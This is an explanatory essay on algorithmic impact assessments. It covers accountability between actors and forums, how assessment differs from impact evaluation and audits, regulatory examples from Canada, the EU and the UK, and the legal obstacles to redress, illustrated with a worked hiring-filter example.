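# Algorithmic Impact Assessment: Assigning Accountability and Reducing Harm from Algorithmic Systems

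## What an algorithmic impact assessment is, and how it differs from measuring a change

An algorithmic impact assessment (AIA) is a procedure in which those who build or use an algorithmic system describe it, work out whom it might harm, and answer for what they do about those harms. An algorithmic system here means software that makes or supports decisions about people, together with the data, staff and rules around it. For example, it could be a credit-scoring model plus the bank's policy on who may override it, or a risk score for child-abuse reports plus the call handlers who read it. AIA procedures differ a good deal. Canada requires its federal agencies to complete an AIA for automated decision systems, the European Union's AI Act imposes a related duty on some organisations, and researchers, companies and campaigners have proposed their own versions.

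Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, gave AIAs three aims: delineating accountability, making visible the harms that algorithmic systems cause, and "ensuring practical steps are taken to ameliorate those harms". Delineating accountability means settling who must answer for a system, and to whom. Making harms visible is the part that calls for measurement. The last aim requires somebody to change the system, switch it off or compensate people, and is more a hope than a practice. In a companion paper, *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments*, the same five researchers (Watkins, Moss and colleagues, 2021) conceded that an assessment does not reduce harm by itself, but gives other people information they may or may not act on.

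### Harm, impact, and who answers

A harm is an adverse consequence as a person or a community experiences it, such as a lost job, a wrongful arrest, or a child taken from home. An impact is the category or measure an assessment uses to represent that harm so that an institution can act on it. In environmental assessment, for example, before a company builds beside a river, assessors estimate how much pollution the water will carry with the project and without it. The impact is the difference between the two estimates. The resulting harms are that people fall ill, crops become inedible, and families stop going to the river. Metcalf and colleagues point out that the assessors measure none of these harms directly.

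Institutions have a decent reason for working this way. An agency can cap a pollutant, compare its levels at two sites and fine a company that exceeds the cap, but it can't do any of that with a spoiled riverbank. Someone has to choose the stand-in, though, and people tend to choose what they can count. Watkins and colleagues observe that a development's effect on a city's tax base is easier to measure than its effect on a neighbourhood's sense of community, so the tax base gets into the assessment. They regard the choice of impacts as an ethical one because it puts some people's concerns ahead of others'.

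Metcalf and colleagues count a harm as an impact only when someone is obliged to identify it and then justify it or put it right. This requires an actor and a forum, terms they borrow from the scholar Mark Bovens. The actor is the party that must explain and justify the system, such as the developer that built it or the deployer that put it to use. The forum is the body the actor answers to, which can question, judge and impose consequences. The assessor is whoever carries out the assessment, inside or outside the organisation.

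A gas project in Wyoming had all of these. *Assembling Accountability* (2021), a longer study by the same five researchers for the New York research institute Data & Society, describes how the Anadarko oil company applied in 2014 to drill dozens of wells across 1,840 acres of federal land. Anadarko, the actor, hired a consultancy as the assessor. The consultancy sent fieldworkers to record the state of the air, soil and water, the vulnerable species and the historic remains. It graded each likely impact by severity, recommended ways to reduce it, and compared the full plan with a smaller one and with not drilling at all. The forum was the Bureau of Land Management, the federal agency that could refuse the permit. The agency took public comments and then granted the permit.

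### Assessment and impact evaluation

The phrase "impact assessment" sounds like the name of a measurement, and a neighbouring discipline does measure impact in that sense. Impact evaluation is the study of how much an outcome changed because of an intervention. The World Bank's *Impact Evaluation in Practice* (2011), a handbook for people who run development programmes, defines its subject by attribution: the evaluator wants only the part of a change that the programme caused. In the simplest form,

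effect = outcome with the programme − outcome for the same people without it.

Nobody can observe the second term, called the counterfactual. Evaluators have to estimate it, usually from a comparison group, as the Inter-American Development Bank explains in its definition.

The subtraction matters because a change over time can mislead badly. Fertility in Indonesia fell by 22% between 1970 and 1980 and by 25% between 1981 and 1990, while government spending on family planning kept rising. Research recounted in the World Bank handbook found that family planning had only a moderate effect, though many observers had credited it with the drop in fertility. Higher wages and the empowerment of women, who had gained schooling over the same years, explained 70% of the decline. The government moved money from contraceptive subsidies to girls' education.

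Researchers have evaluated algorithmic systems by measuring change. In 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced a tool that gives call screeners a risk score for children reported as possibly abused. *Examining the Black Box* (2020), by the Ada Lovelace Institute and DataKind UK, summarises a Stanford evaluation that compared the periods before and after the tool's introduction. Screeners became moderately more accurate about which reports to investigate and slightly less accurate about which to drop, and the evaluators found no large or consistent differences between racial or age groups. The county changed its policies at the same time, so the results reflect both changes and cannot show the effect of the score alone. The evaluators acknowledged that the results also don't establish whether children were safer.

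Assessors use counterfactuals, as evaluators do, and the Wyoming consultants used two. A fiscal assessment compares a city's budget with and without a new development, and a human rights assessment starts from the state of those rights in a country before a company's activities changed it. Assessors often have less evidence than evaluators because the project does not exist yet, and Metcalf and colleagues describe assessment as partly a thought experiment.

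The World Bank handbook sorts evaluation questions into descriptive ones (what is going on?), normative ones (how does that compare with what should be going on?) and questions of cause and effect. An impact evaluation is built around cause and effect. An AIA must also answer the first two kinds of question and decide which effects count, who answers for them and what must follow. Impact evaluations also tend to estimate an average over everyone a programme reaches, and that average can be good even when a small group does badly, unless the sample is large enough to analyse groups separately. Assessors can also overlook small groups, and Watkins and colleagues warn that weighing harms against benefits can excuse severe harm to a few because many benefit slightly.

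Both terms have more than one meaning. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and DataKind UK, a charity that lends data scientists to other charities, use "algorithmic impact assessment" for both risk assessments made before a system goes live and impact evaluations made afterwards. The World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group lists four meanings of "impact evaluation", one of which is simply an evaluation that takes place five to ten years after a project ends.

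### A hiring filter

In a hypothetical example, an employer uses software to filter job applications from 1,000 qualified men and 1,000 qualified women. The software wrongly rejects 100 of the men (10%) and 200 of the women (20%). The gap of ten percentage points is a measurement that an AIA could use as the impact. The harm is that the wrongly rejected applicants don't get the jobs. Data & Society also distinguishes unequal error rates from the harm of being unfairly excluded from a job.

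The harm a gap in error rates causes depends on how many posts the employer fills. Suppose that everyone who passes the filter is qualified and that the employer fills 170 posts at random from the 900 men and 800 women who remain. On average it hires 90 men and 80 women. If the filter had made errors at the men's rate for both groups, the employer would have hired 85 of each, so women lose five jobs because of the gap. With the same ten-point gap, women would lose half a job on average if there were 17 posts, and fifty if there were 1,700.

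An impact evaluation would compare the filter with the process it replaced. Before the employer bought the filter, its recruiters read applications by hand and wrongly rejected 15% of the qualified men and 30% of the qualified women. That left 850 men and 700 women for the 170 posts, and the employer hired about 93 men and 77 women. The filter wrongly rejected 50 fewer men and 100 fewer women than the recruiters had, and women gained about three jobs, so an evaluator could correctly report that it did some good. A critic could also correctly object that women lost five jobs compared with what they would have had under an even-handed filter. More data would not settle which comparison should guide the decision.

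So with every number above in hand, the people responsible for an assessment would still have to settle:

- whether wrongful rejections are the right thing to count, when the filter may also turn away people with career breaks or put some off applying at all;
- which baseline to use (the old recruiters, an even-handed filter, no filter);
- how large a gap is tolerable, and who gets to say so;
- who answers for it: the vendor that built the filter, the employer that bought it, or the manager who set the cut-off;
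- to whom they answer, and whether that body can order the employer to stop;
- what must happen next, whether retraining, human review of rejections or withdrawal;
- what the employer owes the 200 women, who probably have no idea that software turned them down;
- when somebody will check again.

Even the error rates reflect a choice. The employer could loosen the cut-off and wrongly reject fewer qualified people, but more unqualified ones would get through. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020), a proposal from researchers mostly at Google, calls the trade-off between these two kinds of error a question about values. Its example is a screening tool for child abuse. A false alarm can break up a family that might have recovered, and a missed case can leave a child injured or dead. A statistician can report how many of each to expect at a given cut-off, but those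 figures don't settle how many false alarms are acceptable to prevent one missed case.

### Audits, model cards and datasheets

An audit tests how a system performs against stated criteria. Raji and colleagues quote an engineering standard that defines an audit as an independent evaluation of whether a product conforms to the applicable rules, plans and specifications. An auditor therefore starts with criteria already set, whereas choosing the criteria is part of an AIA.

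The Ada Lovelace Institute and DataKind UK found people using "audit" for two different activities. A bias audit tests one hypothesis about a system, generally from outside, by comparing its inputs with its outputs. The best-known case is *Gender Shades*, in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru ran photographs of people with a wide range of skin types through commercial face-analysis services from Microsoft, IBM and Face++. The services misclassified the gender of darker-skinned women most often. A regulatory inspection checks a whole system against a body of law. The inspector normally has legal powers or the company's cooperation, and may interview staff and read documents as well as test outputs.

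A good bias audit would find the ten-point gap in the hiring filter, and an assessor would find that result useful. But an audit that finds no gender bias doesn't show whether the filter is biased by disability or age. A system can also do harm while meeting its specification, a problem that Data & Society calls the specification dilemma. Face recognition has led to wrongful arrests by misidentifying people. Even if it made no errors, it could still frighten people away from a demonstration, which is a harm that accuracy tests don't measure.

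Auditors also differ in how much of a system they can examine. Data & Society distinguishes first-party auditors, who are on the company's staff; second-party auditors, whom the company hires and gives internal access; and third-party auditors, who have no tie to the company and see only the system's outputs. Third-party auditors are free to publish but can be wrong about the system's internals, whereas second-party auditors know more but may not be able to share it.

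These terms are not used consistently. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* notes that "algorithmic audit" has no settled meaning, and that laws mentioning audits may be referring to a self-assessment such as an AIA. Raji and colleagues instead make the assessment part of the audit. In their scheme for auditing inside a company, a social impact assessment is one of the documents the auditors write in the first stage.

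Model cards and datasheets are records. A datasheet accompanies a dataset and explains why someone collected it, what it contains and how they gathered it. A model card accompanies a trained model and reports how it performed in tests, which uses its makers intended and which they rule out. Both exist because teams pass datasets and models to one another without passing on their history. The vendor of the hiring filter might disclose in a model card that the error rate for women is twice that for men. The employer could read this and buy the filter anyway, without having to explain the decision to anyone. Metcalf and colleagues expect such documents to make AIAs far quicker and more thorough to complete, but deny that the documents amount to accountability on their own.

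### Before deployment or after

Most assessors in older fields work before a project starts, predicting its effects from earlier cases, test results and the design. Human rights assessors usually work afterwards and try to establish what a company's conduct has already caused. Watkins and colleagues give an argument for each approach. Before deployment, people can still change or reject the design, and the public can object early enough to influence the decision. Assessing a system after deployment can detect effects that nobody was equipped to predict, which may matter most and appear only once the system is in use.

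The employer could find the gap before launch by running the hiring filter on last year's applications, but that test would not show that applicants would start writing for the software or that recruiters would stop reading borderline cases. An assessor who came a year later might see both changes, but by then the 200 women would have missed out on their jobs.

The choice is harder for software than for a gas well, because developers patch and retrain systems continually and organisations find new uses for them. Lenders' credit scores, for example, now help decide who gets a flat and what people pay for insurance. An assessment can happen before the important features exist, or happen only once and become out of date. Ada Lovelace Institute and DataKind UK therefore say that organisations can continue the advance assessment as monitoring. Each kind of work also informs the other, because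 anyone who investigates a harm later will need a record of what the designers decided and why.

### Where the form comes from

The model is environmental. The US National Environmental Policy Act, in force since 1970, made federal agencies study the environmental effects of projects before approving them. Its drafters could have fought for more substantive laws or over who ran the agencies. According to the history that Watkins and colleagues draw on, they hoped instead that making agencies disclose the effects would change the projects. Lawsuits, later statutes and scholarship then widened the list of impacts, which came to include archaeological sites, traffic, and whether the same communities had already borne more than their share of damage. Other fields took up the form and changed it. Data & Society compared five versions:

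| Assessment | What counts as an impact | A harm behind it | Usual timing | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental | Change in water, air, soil or habitat | Illness, ruined crops | Before | Permitting agency |
| Fiscal | Change in a city's budget | Worse schools, slower fire service | Before | City council, then voters |
| Privacy (US agencies) | Risks in how an agency handles personal information | Exposure of private details | During design | Mostly the agency itself |
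| Human rights | Change in the standing of a right | Violence, displacement | Usually after | Mostly the company itself, then public opinion |
| Data protection (EU) | Risk to people's rights from the use of their data | Misuse of data by hackers, firms or the state | Before, then continuing | Data protection authority |

The entries in the last column differ widely. A US agency has had to assess its own privacy risks since the E-Government Act of 2002, and for the most part it also decides whether its assessment is good enough. A company that commissions a human rights assessment chooses which findings to act on. European data protection law requires organisations to carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before high-risk processing of personal data, and a regulator can enforce this requirement with fines.

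In a fiscal assessment, the impact measured can be very different from what people care about. In 2016 the city council of Menlo Park, California, commissioned a study of a proposed development. The consultants reduced the quality of schools, the safety of streets and the supply of jobs to a single figure, the effect on the city's budget. This let councillors weigh very different things together, but a parent worried about a crowded classroom might not have recognised that concern in the result.

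In 2017 the legal scholar Andrew Selbst recommended impact assessments for predictive policing, partly because police forces were buying software they could not describe, and having to explain it would make them learn about it. In 2018 the AI Now Institute proposed assessments for algorithms used by public agencies in general. Canada's directive on automated decisions came into force in April 2020. Officials there fill in an online questionnaire about a system's purpose, the stakes and whether its effects are reversible. The score sets a risk level, which determines further requirements. A 2019 bill in the US Congress would have required large companies to assess their algorithms, but it did not pass.

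The most prominent later addition is the European Union's fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). Article 27 of the AI Act requires public bodies that deploy certain high-risk systems, and private firms that score people for credit or insurance, to carry out a FRIA before first use. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), it covers the system's purpose, the people it affects, the specific risks, the human oversight, and the plan if those risks come about. India, by contrast, has no statutory AIA. A legal duty to carry out an assessment does not guarantee that it will be effective. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of the Canadian government's register of AI systems, notes that effectiveness depends on institutional incentives and on how officials carry out the assessments.

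### Who takes part

An AIA can involve a surprising number of people, and few of them have the same interest in it.

- Designers and engineers choose the data and the acceptable errors, and know most about how the system works.
- The developer, often an outside vendor, builds the system and may treat its workings as a trade secret.
- The deployer buys or commissions it and decides where to use it, sometimes without understanding it well.
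- Front-line staff such as recruiters and call screeners act on its output, or override it.
- Assessors gather the evidence and write the assessment, and may depend on the actor for both access and fees.
- Auditors supply tests of particular properties.
- Regulators, procurement offices and courts can serve as the forum, if the law gives them the power.
- Researchers, journalists and advocacy groups bring harms to light from outside and rely on publicity to get a response.
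- Affected communities are the people whose lives the system's decisions touch, whether or not they ever use it; they know the harms at first hand and usually have the least say.

Supporters of AIAs disagree about which of these people should be in charge. Some think an assessment achieves little unless the actor answers to an outside body that can demand changes. Others want organisations to assess themselves, since their own staff can see the data and code and can still change the design. Supporters of a rights-based approach want assessors to ask how the system affects each human right in turn. Advocates of public participation want affected people to have notice, a chance to comment and a way to challenge the outcome. Some critics oppose making assessments compulsory at all. Much of the disagreement depends on whether assessments find the harms that people suffer, and whether organisations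 behave differently after carrying them out.

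## The case that an assessment must answer to an outside body

Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss, Elizabeth Anne Watkins, Ranjit Singh and Madeleine Clare Elish argue in *Assembling Accountability* that an assessment makes nobody accountable unless it goes to someone who can order changes. In their view, a company that studies its own software carefully and fixes some of the problems it finds still hasn't answered to anyone, because it alone decided which problems to fix.

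### What accountability requires

Metcalf and colleagues start from Mark Bovens's definition of accountability, which they break into five parts: an actor, a forum, a structured relationship between the two, criteria for what the actor's account must cover, and consequences for the actor. In the Wyoming gas case, the relationship was a permit procedure, the criteria were a list of environmental effects, and the consequence was that the Bureau of Land Management might refuse the permit. Without that possibility, the company would have paid for an assessment that served only as publicity.

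Software fits this scheme less neatly than a gas well, because many people are involved in it and it keeps changing. Maranke Wieringa, who reviewed the research on algorithmic accountability, extended the definition accordingly. In Wieringa's "networked" version, accountability follows a system through the stages of its life, and the managers who chose it, the developers who built it and the staff who use it all have to explain themselves. They may answer to several forums, inside or outside the organisation. An account can be modular, covering one aspect of a system, or integral, covering the whole. For the hiring filter, the vendor might give a good modular account of the training data and the employer a good one of the cut-off, while nobody explains why the two together reject twice as many qualified women as men.

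Metcalf and colleagues add a requirement that actors and forums justify to each other how they chose what to measure. An employer that adopts its vendor's test of error rates would have to defend the test as well as report the results.

In a later paper, *A relationship and not a thing*, Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2022) blame some of the confusion in this field on a "grammatical illusion". The phrase "algorithmic accountability" makes accountability sound like a feature of the software, so publishing how an algorithm works seems to provide it. They see accountability as a relationship between developers, regulators and the public, and think the word means little if the people a system affects cannot get it changed.

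A company that commissions a human rights assessment and then chooses which findings to act on, as Facebook did over Myanmar, is both the actor giving an account and the forum judging it. Even if the account is full and the criteria are sensible, the forum has the same interests as the actor, and the company faces only the consequences it is willing to impose on itself. Defenders of human rights assessments reply that the public acts as a second forum, through censure and boycotts. That reply is partly convincing when the company publishes the assessment, but the company usually decides whether to publish.

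Metcalf and colleagues at Data & Society call self-study "certainly preferable to no study". They allow that an ombudsman could in theory act as a forum inside the institution, but they still want the actor to answer to someone external. One of their worries is that a company judging its own compliance will come to define what compliance means.

A legal duty to assess can fall well short of this standard. The 2019 US bill let companies decide whether to publish their assessments and gave nobody the job of scrutinising the results. According to Oduro, Moss and Metcalf (2022), in *Obligations to assess*, a 2022 version would have gone further by requiring companies to supply summaries for a public repository run by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency.

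### How impacts and responsibility depend on each other

The group's central theoretical claim is that people construct impacts and accountability together, which they call co-construction. The dependence runs both ways.

The choice of what to measure depends on who is held accountable. The 200 qualified women whom the hiring filter wrongly rejected are harmed whether or not anyone counts the harm. Suppose a law makes employers answer for unequal treatment of applicants. The employer needs something to report and the regulator needs something to judge, so they settle on the gap in error rates, and the ten percentage points become an impact. If the law had made the vendor responsible instead, the vendor and the regulator might have chosen the average gap across all the vendor's customers, which could be three points and would hide this employer's ten.

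To hold an employer responsible, a regulator also needs a measurable definition of failure that the parties agree on. If a law simply tells employers to be fair, the regulator will struggle to show that anyone has broken it. The employer can say that it hired more women than last year, the rejected applicants can say that the filter misjudged them, and both can be right.

In practice, people work out both together over years. A legislature passes a general duty, assessors propose measures, opponents challenge them in court, and the courts gradually settle through precedent what an adequate assessment contains. The long list of environmental impacts in US law grew this way. Metcalf and colleagues note that "constructed" impacts are still real. Pollution is in the river before anyone writes a standard for it, but the standard lets a chemist, a biologist and a permitting agency act on it together.

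Part of the thesis is true by definition. Buolamwini and Gebru measured unequal error rates in face-analysis services, though no law obliged the companies to answer for them. If someone objects that this was an impact without accountability, the group can reply that their definition of "impact" requires accountability, so the error rates were only evidence of a harm.

There is decent evidence that responsibility influences what gets measured. American researchers on algorithmic fairness have concentrated on differences between the groups protected by Title VII, the US employment discrimination law. Metcalf and colleagues attribute this partly to companies wanting to limit their liability and agencies wanting to show compliance. The field now has good tools for finding those disparities and much weaker ones for other harms. Oduro and colleagues warn that people outside the familiar categories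 may have to win recognition as a group before they can get justice.

### Ten components and how they fail

Data & Society compared five older kinds of assessment and found the same ten components in all of them. It recommends no single arrangement for algorithms, since a good one will depend on the field, but it describes how each component can fail people.

An assessment regime needs a *source of legitimacy*, usually a statute and an agency to enforce it. The statute may be too vague to bind anyone, the agency may lack the money and staff to carry it out, or people may disagree about what the assessment is for. Where a technology is bitterly controversial, an organisation can defend itself by citing the lack of settled norms when something goes wrong. The arrangement can also fail if the *actors and forum* are the same institution. Even an independent forum may have no power, or may let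 the actor decide what counts as an adequate assessment and receive only a checklist.

The *catalysing event* is whatever triggers an assessment. Federal funding triggers one for many American building projects, while Nike assessed its effects on human rights after allegations of child labour in its supply chain. Broad exemptions make assessments easier to avoid. If a law covered only software that makes the final decision, an employer could escape it by having a recruiter click "confirm" on every rejection. An assessment can also start too late to change the design. The *time frame* causes similar problems if assessors work too early, too late or only once.

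*Public access* can fail even when the organisation publishes everything, because the assessment may be so long and technical that a layperson learns little from it. There are also good reasons to keep some material private, such as security and the privacy of the people in the data. *Public consultation* fails when the answers don't affect any decision, or when organisers expect unpaid work from people who can't spare the time. The people with the most at stake may not know that the system exists. Consultation also doesn't make an organisation accountable, since it can listen to everybody without having to answer to anyone.

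An assessment's method can be too narrow for the system. Engineers working alone tend to miss social effects, and a closed questionnaire filled in by a developer is unlikely to reveal harms that its writers didn't think of. The assessors may lack expertise or access to the design and have to rely on estimates. They may also lack independence in ways that no contract reveals, since a consultancy that wants repeat business from an industry has reason to go easy on it. Data & Society suggests paying for assessments from other sources or from pooled funds.

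Even good measurements of *impacts* have limits. Assessors must put unlike harms into common terms, and some harms can't be expressed that way. People can also agree on the size of an impact without agreeing on what to do about it. Assessors compare the project with a world without it, but the project comes with plans and promised benefits while the alternative is vague, which makes it harder to argue against building.

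The last component is *harms and redress*. An assessment will not address harms that nobody defined as impacts, so the people who suffer them need a way to report them and get them into the next assessment. Under environmental law, injured people can argue in court that a run of unexpected harms suggests the assessment was inadequate. In 2020 a US court found the assessment for the Dakota Access oil pipeline inadequate.

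The list is useful for analyzing a proposal, but it doesn't rank the failures. A regulator with a small budget would want to know whether to spend it on better methods or on enforcement. The group's own theory suggests enforcement, because good methods don't give anyone the power to fix a powerless forum. If a forum has real power and the public can address it, people can object to bad methods or a missing harm and get them corrected.

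### The assessor's regress

Metcalf and colleagues describe a circular problem in judging whether an assessment has found all the harms that matter. An organisation assesses a system to find out what harms it may cause. To tell whether the assessment was adequate, the organisation would have to compare it with those harms, which it finds by assessing the system.

They call this the assessor's regress, after a problem that the sociologist Harry Collins found in scientific controversies. Scientists trust a result because a good instrument produced it, and they trust the instrument because it produces good results. A second assessment may catch harms that the first missed, so repeating the process can still improve the list, but it can't prove that the list is complete. If organisations are accountable only for the harms their assessments foresee, an organisation that looks less carefully will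 be accountable for fewer harms.

Metcalf and colleagues argue by elimination that only a forum in a legitimate accountability relationship can end the regress. A regulator can't set the list alone because it lacks technical expertise and close contact with affected communities. A company's instruments mostly measure its product's internal performance. Outside auditors rarely see the design and can't order changes, and affected people know the harms but not the system. Together, these parties have the knowledge and authority to agree that an assessment covers enough.

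The weak point is the word "closes", which could mean that the argument stops or that the list is complete. A legitimate forum can end the argument without completing the list, just as a court can end a case with the wrong verdict. Metcalf and colleagues themselves describe regulators who relied on risk assessments to permit levels of lead exposure that later research linked to cognitive and behavioural problems in children. Those regulators had legal authority and scientific advice, but their limits still allowed the harm. Data & Society cite a harsher view from the environmental lawyer Luke Cole, who saw the placing of unwanted facilities in neighbourhoods of people of colour as environmental law working as designed rather than failing.

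The hiring filter shows how a respectable standard can end an inquiry too soon. American regulators and fairness researchers often use the four-fifths rule, which treats a selection process as suspect if a disadvantaged group's selection rate falls below 80% of the advantaged group's. The filter passes 80% of the qualified women and 90% of the qualified men:

80% ÷ 90% ≈ 0.89.

That clears the threshold. The old recruiters would clear it too, since they passed 70% of the women and 85% of the men, a ratio of about 0.82. A forum that adopted the rule would have no reason to look further, even though women would still get five fewer of the 170 jobs than under an even-handed filter. Oduro and colleagues say the rule is dominant in the field despite lacking clear empirical grounding.

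Data & Society would probably accept much of this, since they say that any list of impacts will be incomplete and ask what would make one "complete enough". The defensible version of their claim is that when a forum decides to stop looking for impacts, other people have reason to accept the decision and can later reopen it. A company can also stop looking, say when the budget runs out, but that gives the rejected applicants no reason to accept its decision. This is a good argument for having a forum, but agreement in the forum still isn't good evidence that the list is complete, especially when everybody present has the same blind spot.

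Other evidence does bear on completeness. Assessors can compare the harms they predicted with those that occurred. Or two teams can work separately and compare their lists, much as ecologists estimate an animal population from two rounds of trapping. If one team finds 20 harms and the other 15, with 10 on both lists, the overlap suggests a total of about

20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30,

of which they have found 25. That estimate assumes that a harm one team finds is no likelier than any other to be on the other team's list. Teams with similar training will tend to find the same harms and miss the same ones, so the true total is probably higher. A forum could reasonably demand checks like these, but its members can't replace them by agreeing with each other.

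### Who owes what to whom

The group's papers imply a set of duties running between the people who make, use, judge and live with a system. They look roughly like this:

| Party | What it owes | To whom | What gets in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designers | Reasons for their choice of data, measures and acceptable errors | Their employer and the assessor | They record what interests engineers |
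| Vendor | Design documents, test results and known limits | Deployer, assessor and regulator | Trade secrecy, and contracts that shift liability |
| Deployer | A justification for using the system, and notice to the people it judges | Regulator and affected communities | It may not understand what it bought |
| Maintainer | A record of changes, and a fresh assessment after important ones | Deployer and regulator | Rules that ask for one assessment only |
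| Assessor | An honest statement of impacts, methods and gaps | The forum as well as the client | The client pays the fees |
| Regulator | Scrutiny, enforcement, and reasons for accepting an assessment | The public, if necessary through the courts | It relies on the developer's information |
| Affected communities | Nothing; the others owe them documents, a hearing and a remedy | – | They may not know that software judged them |

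Lawmakers have targeted different parties in this chain. In the examples that Oduro and colleagues compare, a 2021 California bill would have encouraged vendors to submit an assessment when they bid for state contracts. New York City put duties on employers, and the 2022 federal bill covered both companies that develop systems and those that use them. The choice matters because a duty on the deployer doesn't necessarily oblige the vendor to give the deployer any information.

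In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026), the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded that British law puts responsibility in the wrong place. The committee found "far too much freedom" for large developers to pass liability on to the organisations that deploy their systems. Deployers often have less power and fewer resources, and are not in the best position to spot risks or prevent harm. The committee wants responsibility for harm to fall on whoever can best prevent it.

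The Joint Committee on Human Rights explained in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) that the UK laws that could cover AI apply mainly when somebody puts a system to use. Regulators can't test a system before its release, or block it. Louise Hooper, a barrister, told the committee that businesses dealing with each other are left to work out for themselves what is reasonable (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2025). A vendor with a popular hiring filter could therefore use its contract to make a small employer accept all liability for the filter's results while refusing to show how it works, which would leave the employer unable to explain or fix the problems it was liable for.

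The committee proposes a duty of due diligence at every stage of the supply chain, scaled to each party's role and the severity of the risk. It also wants a single statutory regulator. High-risk systems would need approval before anyone could supply or deploy them, as Rijo (2026) reported in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*. The UN human rights office has also recommended due diligence along the whole chain, including data brokers and infrastructure providers, according to CADE's *UN rights office calls for stronger human rights checks on AI systems*.

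Grading liability by role is sensible, because moving it all to developers would make them liable for things they don't control. The vendor of the hiring filter doesn't choose the employer's cut-off and may never see its applicants, and the ten-point gap depends on both. The committee relied heavily on testimony and written submissions, which are better evidence that developers can shift liability than of how often they do.

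Ministers had two months to reply. The campaign group Privacy International reported in *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* that the deadline passed with no commitments. In *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026), the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed independent verification of safety claims, the power to stop a system, and liability and redress among the gaps in British regulation.

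### Who watches the forum

Even a powerful regulator might do nothing. In 2023 Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, in *Taking Algorithms to Courts*, asked what compels a forum to keep making demands, and answered that "the forum needs its own 'forum'". A regulator that gets its information and its measures from developers will drift towards their priorities. So they add the public as a third party, to which the regulator must answer. The chain of accountability ends there, with the people who live with the results. These people can vote, but elections are poorly suited to complaints about a hiring filter, and the researchers concentrate on American courts.

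Those courts are currently hard to use. Developers hold most of the documents and have a reason not to create damaging ones, because a company that knows of a danger can be liable for ignoring it. Plaintiffs also need standing, the right to have a court hear the case, which requires them to show an injury, a link to the defendant's conduct, and something the court could do about it. The Supreme Court requires the injury to be "concrete and particularized", and neither fear of future harm nor a bare breach of procedure is enough.

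Courts look at what happened to one person, which suits algorithmic harms badly. A model learns from data about whole populations, and its errors may raise the risk for everyone in a group. Robert Williams could sue the Detroit police over face recognition because they had wrongly arrested him, but his connection to a history of biased face data would not have been enough.

Plaintiffs who get a hearing then need expert evidence. Judges ask whether a technique has been tested and peer reviewed, what its error rate is, and whether specialists generally accept it. Specialists still disagree about how to measure the effects of Allegheny County's tool, even though it has been heavily studied. In *Newman v. Google*, Black video makers accused YouTube of discriminating in how it flagged their videos. They cited Google's dismissal of Timnit Gebru, who they said had complained of biased filtering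 tools. The court answered that it could not know whether YouTube used the same tools as Google, and YouTube did not have to publish documents that would settle the question.

Metcalf and colleagues think assessments could avoid some of these obstacles, and they again use environmental assessment as their model. Opponents of an American drilling project or pipeline generally sue the agency that accepted the assessment, rather than the company. They can argue that the assessment ignored an impact or measured one badly, or that the agency should have preferred a less harmful design. They still need experts, but the court often only has to decide whether the assessors followed proper scientific procedure, not what the project will do to each plaintiff.

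This would change what an applicant rejected by the hiring filter has to prove. Today she would need to show that she lost the job through discrimination by software she has never seen, and often that somebody intended the discrimination. Under an assessment law modelled on environmental law, she could argue that the regulator accepted an assessment that left out people with career breaks. The assessment would already exist, and she would have a right to read at least part of it. A right to proper procedure would protect an interest that the court might not have recognised directly.

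Harms have entered the law this way before. Disadvantaged communities that already had more than their share of polluting sites sued over assessments that ignored this. They didn't win every case, but the lawsuits and growing public concern led to an executive order that required agencies to consider environmental justice when deciding on permits. Assessors then began to study a harm they had left out. This is the group's best evidence that a forum can add to its list of harms, though the communities had to live beside the sites in the meantime.

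The argument has a gap, because the rulings that now keep people out of court also restrict suits against regulators. If a breach of procedure alone isn't an injury, an applicant can't sue merely because the regulator accepted a careless assessment. She would have to show that the regulator's decision hurt her in particular, which is close to the problem she started with. Legislators could help by writing the right to sue into the statute, and Metcalf and colleagues' hopes depend on good drafting. But they also cite a legal scholar who argues that the precedents on standing make new statutory rights hard to put into practice. Judges who review only procedure may also have to approve a thorough assessment of a harmful system.

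Someone also has to bring the case, and Metcalf and colleagues admit they assume that the public can organise itself. That may not happen when harms are scattered and fall on people with little power. The 200 women have never met, and most don't know that they have anything in common. New York City's law requires employers to tell applicants when they use such software, and it gives access to the courts when employers fail in their transparency duties. By contrast, the US Justice Department's 2022 settlement with Meta over discrimination in housing advertisements imposed a fine and a new advertising system under court supervision, but gave users no new right to see information or to sue.

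Ride-hailing drivers in the Netherlands used EU data protection law to demand the data behind their pay, work assignments and suspensions. They won, and Uber and its competitor Ola had to disclose the data and the logic they applied to it. Because the law gave the drivers their own right to the information, they didn't need an impact assessment or a regulator willing to act for them.

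## The case for assessment by the organisation itself

The Dutch drivers could demand data because Uber and Ola already held it. No court can make a company hand over a record that nobody wrote, and engineers rarely keep a full record of which designs they considered, why they dropped some, and what they thought might go wrong. Only the people doing the work can record those things, and they are also the ones who can still change the design. Supporters of self-assessment base their case on these two advantages.

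Selbst (2021), in *An Institutional View Of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, makes a cautious case for assessment by private companies themselves. He wants assessments to make developers think methodically about a system's effects while it is still easy to change. He also wants developers to record their decisions and reasons so that regulators could hold them to account and write better rules. He treats the companies' involvement as unavoidable rather than ideal. Developers will have some discretion under any law, because a regulator would need expertise and information that only they have.

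Selbst thinks impact assessments are suited to situations where the harms are hard to measure, the people who could estimate them have little reason to try, and the public can't get the information any other way. He believes this is now true of algorithmic systems, and that anyone regulating them without the information would only partly understand what they were regulating.

### What insiders know and can change

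A computer can't directly calculate who will be "a good employee", so the hiring filter's engineers had to choose a number for it to predict instead, such as sales figures, length of stay or performance reviews. Selbst points out that people could defend any of these choices, but that each would produce different results for different groups. Suppose the engineers chose length of stay, and that women in the training data had left their jobs sooner because those employers offered poor parental leave. An engineer who spotted this in the first month could argue for a different target. If nobody spotted it until two years later, the vendor would have to rebuild the filter, and every employer that had bought it would have to reset its cut-off.

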